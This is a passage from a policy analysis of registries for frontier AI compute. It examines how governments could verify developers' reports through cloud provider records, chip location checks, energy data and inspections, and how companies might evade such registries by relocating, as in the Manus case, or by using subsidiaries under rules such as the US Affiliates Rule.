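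Ansari still considers the threshold a good first screen, and it remains the easiest test to apply before a run begins.

### The case for registering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording for a law on large developers covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. Lawmakers would rarely need to revise such a test because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the technology. Officials without technical training can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.

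Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A developer might guard a secret algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of models together, each too small to register, and match the performance of a much larger one. Officials would not learn of these dangers from a list of models, but a register of companies would at least give them someone to question.

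A developer could try to stay below $1 billion by dividing its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that an attempt would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. That seems right for a famous laboratory that suddenly splits up, but less convincing for a new company whose backers spread the money across several entities from the start.

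Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous capabilities could spread to developers well behind the frontier, whom a test based on spending would miss. They admit they have no very good answer to this.

Lawmakers can combine the two tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a law in which one large training run brings the whole company under supervision, and New York's law is close to this. A registry with access conditions still has to make the company its main entry, because officials need an entity that can answer questions, pay fines and be blocked from future purchases. But if an entry contains only a company's name and owners, inspectors have nothing physical to check. The most practical design is probably a register of companies that also lists the clusters each one owns or rents, with a report for each large run.

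### Developers' own reports

The developer knows more about a training run than anyone else, including its purpose, data and exact amount of compute, but it also has the most to gain from a false report. Heim and colleagues note that companies have growing reasons to obscure what they tell governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks.

Banking suggests that few companies will comply with a duty to report if nobody enforces it. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did little to enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' attempts to avoid it.

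Officials can check the amount of compute a developer reports against the chip-hours on its cloud bills and the electricity its data centres used. They have much less evidence for checking its description of the training data or, unless they repeat the tests themselves, its safety test results.

### Cloud providers' records

AI developers often rent their chips from compute providers, which have their own records of how the chips were used. Heim and colleagues propose making these providers intermediaries between governments and developers, much as banks are in efforts to prevent money laundering. Providers would secure their data centres, keep records, verify what customers report and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules.

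Egan and Heim would have a provider begin with know-your-customer checks, collecting proof of incorporation and the names of directors, board members and all beneficial owners. They use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would check this information against government registers and report high-risk customers, such as those on the Entity List. The Vanguard USA (2026) reported that a US rule of November 2026 already makes data centres check who owns or controls their customers.

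These details come from the customer, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the information providers normally collect, including names, addresses and internet locations. They suggest investigating the few customers big enough to train a frontier model as thoroughly as banks investigate risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports.

Usage records are more reliable because the provider creates them. They include the number and type of chips, the hours of use, the power consumption and the traffic between machines. A customer would find it very hard to alter the billing data. The customer could disguise a training run as other work, but this would probably slow the run down.

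Providers can often tell what kind of work a customer is doing without reading its code. In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little contact with the internet. In one experiment, software trained on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs distinguished different kinds of AI work with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues are cautious about this result because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves under controlled conditions, and a 5 per cent error rate could mean many false reports to a regulator. False reports are less of a problem at the very top of the market, where there are so few customers that staff could investigate each doubtful case.

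Providers don't normally inspect their customers' code and data, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes inspection technically impossible. The same technology might eventually let a customer prove a single fact, such as having run a particular safety test, without revealing anything else. Nobody had fully tested this for large training runs when Heim and colleagues wrote.

They also acknowledge that many leading developers own their data centres or work closely with the company that does. OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. If a developer runs its own data centre, the provider's records also come from the developer, so they can't independently verify its report. Even a separate provider may hesitate to report a customer that brings in billions of dollars. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing that a company supplies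 to itself, but officials would then need another source, such as electricity meter readings, to check what the company reports.

Customers can also avoid a reporting threshold by splitting their work among providers. Some US bank customers did this with cash, breaking up transactions to stay below the $10,000 threshold for reporting. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime. Egan and Heim want compute providers to share information so that they can recognize customers who split their computing work in the same way, but they warn that US competition law may restrict such sharing. A registry could avoid this problem by collecting each provider's figures and calculating each customer's total itself.

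The cost should be manageable because a compute scheme would cover very few customers. Banks have to check millions, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274 billion worldwide on financial crime compliance in 2022.

Providers are also best placed to apply an access condition. Under one model that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large run, and the provider would confirm the notification before switching on the chips. Requiring proof of good standing instead would take little more than a change to the form.

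### Chip sales and location checks

Chip makers, server makers and distributors each know whom they sold to, and customs offices hold the shipping papers. But none of them necessarily knows where a chip ends up, because a buyer can lie about its plans and a reseller can pass chips on without telling the manufacturer. Officials can compare one company's sales with the next company's purchases, or inspect a data centre for chips with the serial numbers listed on the invoice.

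In Malaysia, enforcing chip export rules can depend on shipping records. Since July 2025, anyone exporting US-made AI chips from the country, or moving them through it, has needed a permit, according to The Sun Malaysia's *MITI's AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*. Permit records would miss smuggled chips, because smugglers do not apply for permits. In November 2026, reporters asked the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about chips leaving the country illegally. He replied that the government would need to know who had sent them and see the shipping manifests before it could act, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

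A location check could show whether a chip is still roughly where its owner claims. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and in practice within about 1,000, because light is slower in optical fibre. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The method's weak point is the key, since anyone who extracted it could reply from a different machine.

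The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that a developer can get around both location checks and shipment records by renting computing power in another country. A chip in Johor would correctly report its location even if a company in Shenzhen were using it.

Chips that could verify more than their location, such as what kind of training they were doing, are further off. The Board reports that some experts think a system rival governments could trust would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it will never be possible. The Board expects any scheme to begin with simpler tools, such as self-reports and tamper-resistant digital logs.

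### Energy data

Electricity companies meter every large data centre, and an operator would find it hard to falsify a meter that someone else owns. A site with a 2-megawatt connection can't be running the 29,000 chips in the example, because each H100 draws up to 700 watts and together they need about 20 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling.

Meter readings are much less useful for working out what a large site is doing. The same chips might be training a model or answering users, and Heim and colleagues note that power use does not rise in proportion to the work done. Energy data can therefore rule out an impossible claim, but confirming a plausible one takes other evidence.

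The EU has tried to collect such data on a large scale. Its Energy Efficiency Directive requires larger data centres to report their energy and water use to a European database. A planned rating scheme that builds on it will cover data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for about 700 H100s, or a fortieth of the number in the example. In the first round, in 2024, about 770 data centres reported, roughly 36 per cent of those required to, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The percentage is approximate because the Commission had to estimate how many were required to report.

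Some EU member states sent no data, and some data centres reported that their computers had used more electricity than the whole building, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. The article quotes Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which helped prepare the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). He expects later reporting rounds to go better and wants the system to flag impossible entries immediately.

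Colocation centres caused particular trouble. The landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenants bring their own servers, so the landlord knows how much electricity the site uses but often not what the computers are. The problem would be worse for a compute registry, because information about the computers is what it would most need. It would have to require reports from tenants as well as landlords.

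Outsiders can do little to catch mistakes. Only 44 of 186 large data centres in the Netherlands had public electricity figures, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*, which reported on Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026). For that investigation, journalists requested the data in all 27 EU member states, and many authorities replied that they did not have it or that it was confidential. A registry can work with confidential entries, but then its own staff have to find the false ones.

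Operators may soon have more reason to report carefully. The Commission proposed the rating scheme in September 2026, and the first labels are due in August 2027, according to Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026).

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose both their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, Johari announced on 12 November 2026. The government also wants to know the location of each centre and the operators and cloud companies behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Of 117 approved projects, 55 had begun operating.

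The two figures are more useful when compared. If a data centre had imported 10,000 H100s, the chips alone could draw 7 megawatts. If the whole site was using only 2 megawatts, most of the chips were either idle or somewhere else. Johari said that some tenants had rented space, imported chips and later re-exported them. A careful smuggler could hide the missing power use by running older machines instead, and Tom's Hardware, cited by The Vanguard USA, considers it "virtually impossible" to count chips from power use alone. Tom's Hardware also noted that Johari had not said whether operators would have to give chip models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

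The plan has since narrowed, and operators will have to declare only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). That suits a government trying to satisfy Washington, but a general registry of compute would also need to count Chinese-made chips. Johari's ministry did not yet have details of the centres' customers in China. An analyst told the paper that operators had never had to disclose such information, that most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that colocation landlords might not know who was using the machines. The Digital Ministry, which is drafting the law, expects to present a bill to Parliament in 2027, so there is no data yet on how many operators respond.

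### Inspections and whistleblowers

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, read their serial numbers and compare the results with the sales records, the electricity bill and the company's entry in the register. Inspection is therefore the best check on most of the other data. But it covers one site on one day, and an operator with enough warning can move equipment or pause a job. Inspectors also need to know that the site exists and have a legal right to enter it, a right they may lack if the site is abroad.

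Monitoring equipment could collect data between inspectors' visits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and network monitors that inspectors could fit to existing machines and that would report any tampering. These would be AI's closest equivalent to the position reports that fishing vessels send automatically. They would record how much energy the chips used and how much they communicated, but not what they were computing. For the most sensitive work, the Board suggests data centres that rival countries build and guard together.

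Whistleblowers may know things the equipment can't measure, such as why a company started a run or whether managers told staff to leave it out of a report. They can also be mistaken or have a grudge. Legal protection for whistleblowers is one of the Board's four means of verification. The US has gone further in banking, where a December 2022 law increased the rewards for successful tips about money laundering. Officials can test a tip much faster if they already have the usage records, because they can look up the cluster and week the employee names.

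## Can an AI company move out of a registry's reach?

Inspections and meter readings help a government only if it can act on what it learns, which is harder when the company or its machines are abroad. An AI company can relocate by moving its headquarters, putting its data centres in another country, placing the unit that trains its models under foreign law, or ending its sales in a market. A registry that still binds the company after one of these moves may not bind it after another.

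### Four kinds of move

| Move | What the old jurisdiction loses | What it can still deny |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Easy access to executives and records | Local customers, local data centres and any exports it controls |
| Data centres | Inspections, meter readings and the power to switch machines off | Local customers and finance, and new chips if it controls their export |
| Legal seat of the training unit | Direct authority over the company that owns the model | Whatever the rest of the group needs there, if the law counts affiliates |
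| Withdrawal from the market | Customers as a source of pressure, and often its legal authority | Chips, computing and finance, if the company still gets them there |

Start-ups move their headquarters fairly often. Tech Trenches' *Europe Regulated Itself Out of the AI Race*, a commentary critical of EU regulation, reports that 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 reached valuations of $1 billion or more, and that 40 of them moved to the US. Lovable, an AI company with a Swedish team, is registered in Delaware. The article suggests that such companies go where the investors are. A company that moves can keep its European customers, but if it does, it also keeps the duties under EU law that come with serving them.

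Moving only the legal seat of the training unit is cheaper still, since it takes little more than setting up a new company and signing some contracts. This would have avoided the draft US reporting rule of 2024, which left out foreign subsidiaries, but it would achieve little in New York, where affiliates' revenues count.

Data centres are much harder to move, but a company can leave its existing ones where they are and build the next ones abroad.

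### Rules tied to local users

New York, the EU and China apply their rules to models or services offered locally, wherever the company has its headquarters. A developer that moved from Paris to Abu Dhabi but kept its French customers would have the same duties, and France could still threaten to cut off its sales there.

If a developer withdraws from the market, the law no longer binds it unless the law also covers training or internal use. The government also loses the threat of cutting off the developer's customers in that market, because the developer has already given them up.

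Companies are therefore likely to withdraw only from markets where complying would cost more than the profit they make there. A developer that makes $3 billion in annual profit from the EU would comply with a new duty there that costs $30 million a year. If it makes $10 million a year from a small country that imposes the same duty separately, it would save $20 million a year by blocking that country's users. A small country can avoid this by accepting the paperwork that the developer already files elsewhere, which brings the extra cost close to zero.

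After a company withdraws from a country, criminals could still use its model to attack hospitals or banks there, and the country's registry would have no entry for the model.

### The case that frontier companies can't leave the US

The US can withhold more than access to its market. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop a frontier developer from leaving and probably would. According to the paper, a company that wanted to escape US pressure altogether couldn't keep renting computing from American cloud providers, so it would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.

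Under US export rules, moving a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if its owner stays the same, and the president can tighten the rules without asking Congress. A frontier developer could hardly move its chips in secret, because it would need to move millions, whereas smugglers often move a few thousand at a time.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and stop transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any relocation would meet the foreign-interest requirement because it would involve a foreign landlord, bank or supplier. Violations can lead to prison, and banks, shippers or cloud providers that helped the company would also be liable.

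A company might respond by abandoning its American assets and starting again abroad. Redwood Research thinks the company would then lose its competitive position, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers of computing to frontier developers, have almost all their AI data centres in the US. The location of computing is the least supported part of this argument. Redwood Research found no good estimates of where each developer's computing is, though planned data centres also seemed to be almost all in the US.

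*Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Leicht's March 2026 essay on whether US allies could attract Anthropic, compares the company's computing supply with Europe's. About a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were coming online for Anthropic through a project built around a 2.2-gigawatt campus. EuroHPC, the EU's public supercomputing programme, had roughly 57,000 AI chips in total. The most ambitious European project, a one-gigawatt site in France, had only a memorandum of understanding, and the EU's planned "gigafactories" would not open before 2028. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and Leicht doubts it would have given up an early New York listing for a late one in London.

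The last premise concerns replacement chips. Chip makers around the world depend on American equipment and software, so the US could threaten to cut off any that supplied the company. Redwood Research considers building a separate supply chain prohibitively difficult. The company would also lose access to every international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the US.

All this assumes that the president would act. Redwood Research compares the likely shock of an AI company leaving to that of Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and notes that the White House called AI dominance a "national security imperative" in July 2025. Officials have since treated one developer harshly for much less than leaving. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use" of its tools. When it refused, he declared it a supply chain risk, the first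 US company to be given that label, according to Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026). Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that, according to Congressman Ted Lieu, the Commerce Department resorted to an export law to temporarily hold back the release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

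### Where the argument is weaker

The argument that AI companies would struggle to leave the US suddenly is convincing, but it doesn't show that a registry in another country, or even one run by an American state, could keep companies from moving out of its reach.

New York and California lack these powers, which belong to the president. A developer can move its offices and servers from San Francisco to Texas without an export licence, and neither state can freeze its bank account. A president who opposes state AI laws might welcome the move. Other countries with AI developers can regulate through a national government, but they have much less control over chips and capital than the United States does. Germany's Aleph Alpha, once promoted as the country's answer to OpenAI, is now a division of the Canadian company Cohere, according to Tech Trenches.

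A court might also limit what the president can do, because the emergency law requires a threat from abroad and an American company planning to leave is not obviously one. Redwood Research notes a recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs but considers it a different matter because tariffs are taxes, not outright prohibitions. That distinction is plausible, but no court has tested it on a departing company.

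Redwood Research concludes that threatening to leave should not win a company lighter rules if a departure is so easy to block. Leicht similarly thinks a public European offer would give Anthropic no leverage, because the administration knows Anthropic can't accept it. But a company can still threaten to build its next data centre elsewhere, which is much more believable.

The largest gap in the argument is its treatment of gradual expansion abroad. Redwood Research says only that such expansion would probably provoke a backlash and that companies would still find it hard to do without American banks and cloud providers. Yet a growing company can end up with most of its computing abroad without moving any chips. Suppose it has 90 per cent of its computing in the US, doubles the total every year and puts 60 per cent of each year's new chips overseas. The foreign share rises from 10 per cent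 to 35 per cent after one year, about 48 per cent after two and 54 per cent after three.

A single foreign site could host many large training runs. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build. The 29,000 H100s needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days draw about 20 megawatts. Even if half the site's power went to cooling and other equipment, the rest could support about 25 such runs at once. Advanced chips for the Gulf have needed US export licences since 2023, so the US government can block further shipments, but it would find it much harder to reclaim chips already running there.

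Leicht favours gradual expansion and wants a sizeable minority of American developers' computing to be in allied democracies. This would give the host countries leverage, since they could shut down a data centre if its owner broke a promise. Computing that leaves one registry's territory may therefore strengthen a registry in the new host country, if that country wants one. Austria hopes to attract leading AI developers to the EU, though Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, asks whether regulation alone can replace American computing.

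### Writing location into the rules

The US government once tried to limit this kind of expansion in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with various exceptions. Companies from the US and 18 listed allies could apply for a standing approval to build data centres almost anywhere. To keep it, they had to observe limits on where they put their AI computing power, measured in total processing performance (TPP):

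- no more than 25 per cent outside the US and the listed allies
- no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group
- for companies headquartered in the US, no more than 50 per cent outside the US.

The total included computing owned by the company's parent companies and subsidiaries, so a company could not get another allowance by creating a new entity.

A US company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have kept 500,000 abroad, 250,000 of them outside the listed allies, but no more than 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates. Even 70,000 is more than twice the number needed for the 100-day run, so the company could still have done large training runs abroad. But at least half of its chips would have had to stay in the United States, where the government could seize them or cut them off.

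A developer could also have escaped the 50 per cent limit by moving its headquarters and ultimate parent to London, because the limit, as worded, applied to companies headquartered in the US. The other two limits would still have applied.

A company that moved to Abu Dhabi would have faced tighter limits. It would have lost its eligibility for the worldwide approval and had to apply country by country. The national approvals capped each company's computing power in each country at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. The Bureau set these caps roughly 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. A company could therefore have kept training models after moving to the Gulf, but about one generation behind its rivals.

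The rule also required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with exceptions for companies from the listed countries. This requirement applied even to models trained abroad if the developer had used chips made with American technology.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply with most of it. Redwood Research cites the rule as evidence that the US government wants to keep computing at home, but the rescission suggests that an election can change that. The rescission also weakens Redwood Research's claim that taking intellectual property abroad would be illegal, because without the rule's control on model weights, officials might first have to issue a new order. If Lieu's account is right, they can find a legal basis quickly when they want one.

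### Threats to leave and withheld products

AI developers have warned of leaving more often than they have left. In August, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models, and claimed that companies would leave the state if it passed. OpenAI's letter was less direct, saying that the bill would "lead California’s world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" but not that OpenAI itself would go.

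Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that leaving would make no sense because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. That is a good answer to a threat to move headquarters, but it doesn't address the loss of jobs and tax revenue, which may worry a governor most.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody found out who was right. Its successor, SB 53, is a poor test of the threat because it turns companies' voluntary commitments into law, according to the California State Senate. By October 2026, at least one developer, Anthropic, wanted the state to have more power. It told Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to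 block risky*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Meta has gone further by delaying or withholding products. It launched its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after the American launch. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. But it kept Facebook and Instagram running there throughout.

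Withholding a single product is an easy form of withdrawal. The withheld model may never appear on a registry of models, but a registry of companies still covers the developer as long as it sells anything else subject to the rules, and officials can still ask what it is building.

Experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, suggests that large companies rarely leave the whole market to avoid regulation. Tech Trenches reports that fines have approached €6 billion since 2018, and that the American and Chinese companies that received the largest ones paid them and kept operating in the EU. Meta's record €1.2 billion fine equalled less than three days of its 2025 revenue. But the article also cites a study that found a 20.6 per cent fall in the number of EU venture deals led by American investors after the law took effect. An EU registry might therefore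 discourage start-ups from growing in Europe without driving out the big foreign developers.

### Manus and the Chinese response

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, went further than any of these companies. It makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Engineers at a Beijing company developed the first version, which came out in March 2025. Soon afterwards the American investor Benchmark put in $75 million, and the US Treasury began asking about Manus's links to China. By May Manus had moved to Singapore, closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff in China, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows*. Its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands, and Manus stored its data outside China. It was also small enough to move easily, as Chambers put its staff at 105 by December.

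That month Meta agreed to buy Manus for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its services in China, according to the Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). After these changes, Manus would have made all four kinds of move.

China reversed the sale anyway. Its commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026, and the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal, without saying which law they had broken. Meta maintained that the purchase was legal but began to comply. Meta has no operations in China but earns a lot from Chinese advertisers, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada thinks this revenue is probably why it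 didn't fight the order.

Singapore didn't object to China blocking the Meta-Manus deal. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that a technology company's home government decides whether it may leave, as reported in China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). A company that relocates can't assume its new host will protect it.

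Manus resumed independent operations in September. In October its parent raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*. The company was valued at $4 billion, according to press reports, and was hiring teams to develop products for China. By then, the two founders had appeared at a product launch in Singapore, where Manus is still based. China stopped the sale to an American buyer but did not reverse the relocation, and Manus has since turned back to Chinese money and customers.

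Rules in force since 1 July 2026 formalise this power. They let the authorities unwind completed overseas deals and bar investors from transferring restricted technology by sending technical staff abroad, according to The Jerusalem Post. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a deal's value. Jurisdiction depends on where the technology came from, not where the company is registered, according to The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade*.

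The Manus case is weak evidence for what an ordinary registry could achieve. China used no register, and its methods included exit bans and an order without stated reasons, which courts in many countries would strike down. China's enforcement is also selective. Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told AFP that Beijing had previously tolerated moves like Manus's, and according to Asia Times, Beijing still accepts a relocated headquarters if the core technology, data and intellectual property stay behind. Founders who expect to sell to a foreign buyer may now set up abroad before they have built anything for China to claim.

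### Where leaving is costly

Leaving the US altogether would severely hurt a frontier developer as long as the president wants to prevent it and chip makers everywhere depend on American technology. A federal register could therefore impose fairly heavy duties before companies would be better off leaving, though it would need limits on foreign computing, or something similar, to keep that leverage. China can also make leaving harmful to a company, at least if the company's founders or technology come from there.

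The EU can do little to stop a company from moving its offices, machines or legal seat, but giving up EU customers would cost a large developer far more than complying with any duty now in force. New York and California are in a similar position. A developer can move to Texas cheaply, but if it stopped serving New York, it would lose the banks and law firms there as customers.

A developer would lose little by moving an office out of most smaller countries or blocking their users. The exceptions are countries that host computing the developer needs or control something it can't buy elsewhere. The clearest is Taiwan, where the chip maker TSMC is based.

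## Can a company keep good standing while a subsidiary breaks the rules?

A company that would lose too much by leaving might stay on the register and do the forbidden work through a subsidiary. Company law makes this easy because a subsidiary is a separate legal person. It owns its own property, signs its own contracts and is liable for its own debts and fines, while its parent normally risks only its investment. In exceptional cases, courts hold the parent liable anyway, for instance if the subsidiary was a sham.

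Most companies use subsidiaries for ordinary business reasons. When Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026, it kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary so did not have to repay xAI's debts, according to a Reuters report relayed in Teslarati's *SpaceX's xAI merger keeps legal liability and debt at arm's length*. Those debts included at least $12 billion that xAI had taken on with the social network X.

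The same separation would weaken a registry that lists companies by name. If officials remove a developer for hiding a training run, a sister company with the same owners and engineers still has a clean record, and the founders can set up another company within days. Officials can remove the new company too, but only after finding it and building a second case.

The US Entity List identifies foreign parties to which exports of controlled goods need a licence, which officials usually refuse. Until September 2025, an entry covered the named company and its branches in the same country, but not a subsidiary that was "legally distinct". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that even a listed Chinese company's own sales office in Malaysia normally fell outside the entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore kept publishing new rules to add subsidiaries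 by name. Kharon, which sells ownership data, studied the network around one listed firm, Beijing E-Science, and found a company formed a week after the firm was listed.

### Tests that look past the name

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | Subsidiaries, and their own subsidiaries | Owners just under half; control by contract |
| Control | A minority owner that runs the company | Side agreements that officials never see |
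| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Foreign subsidiaries of groups based in a particular country | Groups that move their parent; misconduct by groups based elsewhere |
| Revenue or compute summed across affiliates | A large group that divides itself to stay below a threshold | Partners linked only by contract |
| Disclosure of beneficial owners | People behind shell companies | False filings; stakes below the reporting threshold |

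Majority ownership is the easiest test to apply because officials can check it against a share register. But it can be a poor guide to who controls a company. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies, compares two joint ventures. In the first, two unrelated listed companies each hold 30 per cent and neither has control, yet the venture meets a majority test because their stakes are added together. In the second, one listed company holds 49 per cent and runs the business through special rights, but the venture does not meet the test.

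Founders of technology companies often keep control by issuing shares with different voting rights. A founder who owns 30 per cent of a company in shares with ten votes each has 81 per cent of the votes if everyone else's shares have one vote. A control test would cover this founder, but a test based on owning a majority of shares would not. Control takes more work to establish, because officials have to read shareholder agreements, find out who appoints the board and sometimes decide between conflicting accounts.

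The ultimate parent's location is easier to establish, and US chip controls already use it as a test for some buyers. But the result can depend on what "headquarters" means. After Manus moved, for example, it had a parent registered in the Cayman Islands, offices in Singapore and founders from China. The test also treats all companies from the same country alike, whatever their conduct, so it suits a government worried about a foreign rival better than a registry meant to punish particular offenders.

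Summing across affiliates determines only whether a group is big enough to regulate. Suppose a developer divides the 29,000 chips of the earlier 100-day run equally among five subsidiaries. Each subsidiary could truthfully report only a fifth of the threshold, but adding the five reports together would reveal the run. New York sums affiliates' revenue, but not their compute. Neither sum determines what happens to the other four subsidiaries when one files a false report, so a law can combine affiliates to measure a group's size and still punish each one separately.

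Disclosure of beneficial owners gives officials the facts they need to apply the other tests, but it doesn't change anyone's standing by itself. It can also miss owners whose stakes fall below the reporting threshold. If the threshold were 25 per cent, four allies with 24 per cent each could own 96 per cent of a company without any of them being reported as an owner, unless the rule also required the names of people with substantial control. Kharon has found owners transferring companies to relatives or close associates while the businesses kept the same addresses and overlapping functions. A filing that named the new owner might be accurate but not show who actually controlled the company.

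### How the Affiliates Rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security switched to an ownership test with its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025 and was published in the Federal Register (2025) the next day. The rule extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties, directly or indirectly, alone or together. It does the same for restrictions on a separate list of military users and on people and companies under certain sanctions. The bureau said in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that it was closing a "significant loophole".

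The model was the 50 per cent rule that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control has long used for sanctions. If blocked persons together own at least half of a company, that company is blocked as well, even if it is not on any list. Americans may not deal with it and must freeze any of its property they hold.

The calculation is less obvious than it looks:

| Structure | Listed parties' economic share | Does the rule apply? |
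|---|---|---|
| Two listed companies own 30% and 20% of C | 50% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 50% of B, and B owns 50% of C | 25% | Yes, to both B and C |
| A listed company owns 49% of B and has full control | 49% | No |
| A listed company owns 49% of B and 40% of C, and B owns the other 60% of C | About 69% | Probably not |

The second row follows from what the law firm Davis Polk calls the "light switch" principle (*BIS adopts 50% rule*, 2025). Each company in the chain is either on, meaning it is treated as listed, or off. B is on because a listed company owns half of it, so officials treat B's stake in C as if a listed company held it, rather than multiplying the percentages.

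In the last row the same principle helps the listed company. The rule doesn't cover B because the listed company owns only 49 per cent of it, so B's 60 per cent stake in C isn't counted. The listed company's direct 40 per cent stake in C is too small by itself. Yet its economic share of C is 0.49 × 60 per cent plus 40 per cent, or about 69 per cent. The Treasury would not treat C as blocked, and Davis Polk expects the bureau to follow the Treasury's approach, although the bureau's guidance doesn't repeat this example.

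Even specialists can misread the rule. In comments to the government, the US-China Business Council describes a company in which listed parties hold 30 per cent and 25 per cent, and suggests that the total would fall to 42.5 per cent if another listed party owned half of the second investor. Under the text of the rule, the second investor's whole stake still counts, so the total remains 55 per cent.

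If a company's owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to the company, however small the stake of the owner who faces them. In one of the bureau's examples, a listed company that owns 35 per cent of a joint company faces a near-certain refusal on all US-controlled goods, while a co-owner with 15 per cent faces milder rules. The joint company also faces near-certain refusal, and still would if the two stakes were reversed.

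The rule also extends only downwards, so if a subsidiary is on the Entity List and its parent is not, the parent can go on buying, as Kharon points out. Sister companies can too, as long as listed parties own less than half of them. The bureau only advises exporters to be careful with the parents of listed companies. A business group could therefore give its riskiest work to one subsidiary and, if that subsidiary were listed, keep buying chips through the rest of the group. A registry that copied the rule would let the ultimate parent keep its good standing even if it had ordered the breach.

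American companies are exempt, even if a listed party owns all their shares, although they still need licences for their own exports. This exemption makes some sense in a system built around exports. An AI registry couldn't copy it, because a foreign group could then run a cluster in Texas through an American subsidiary that didn't share the group's standing.

### Unknown owners

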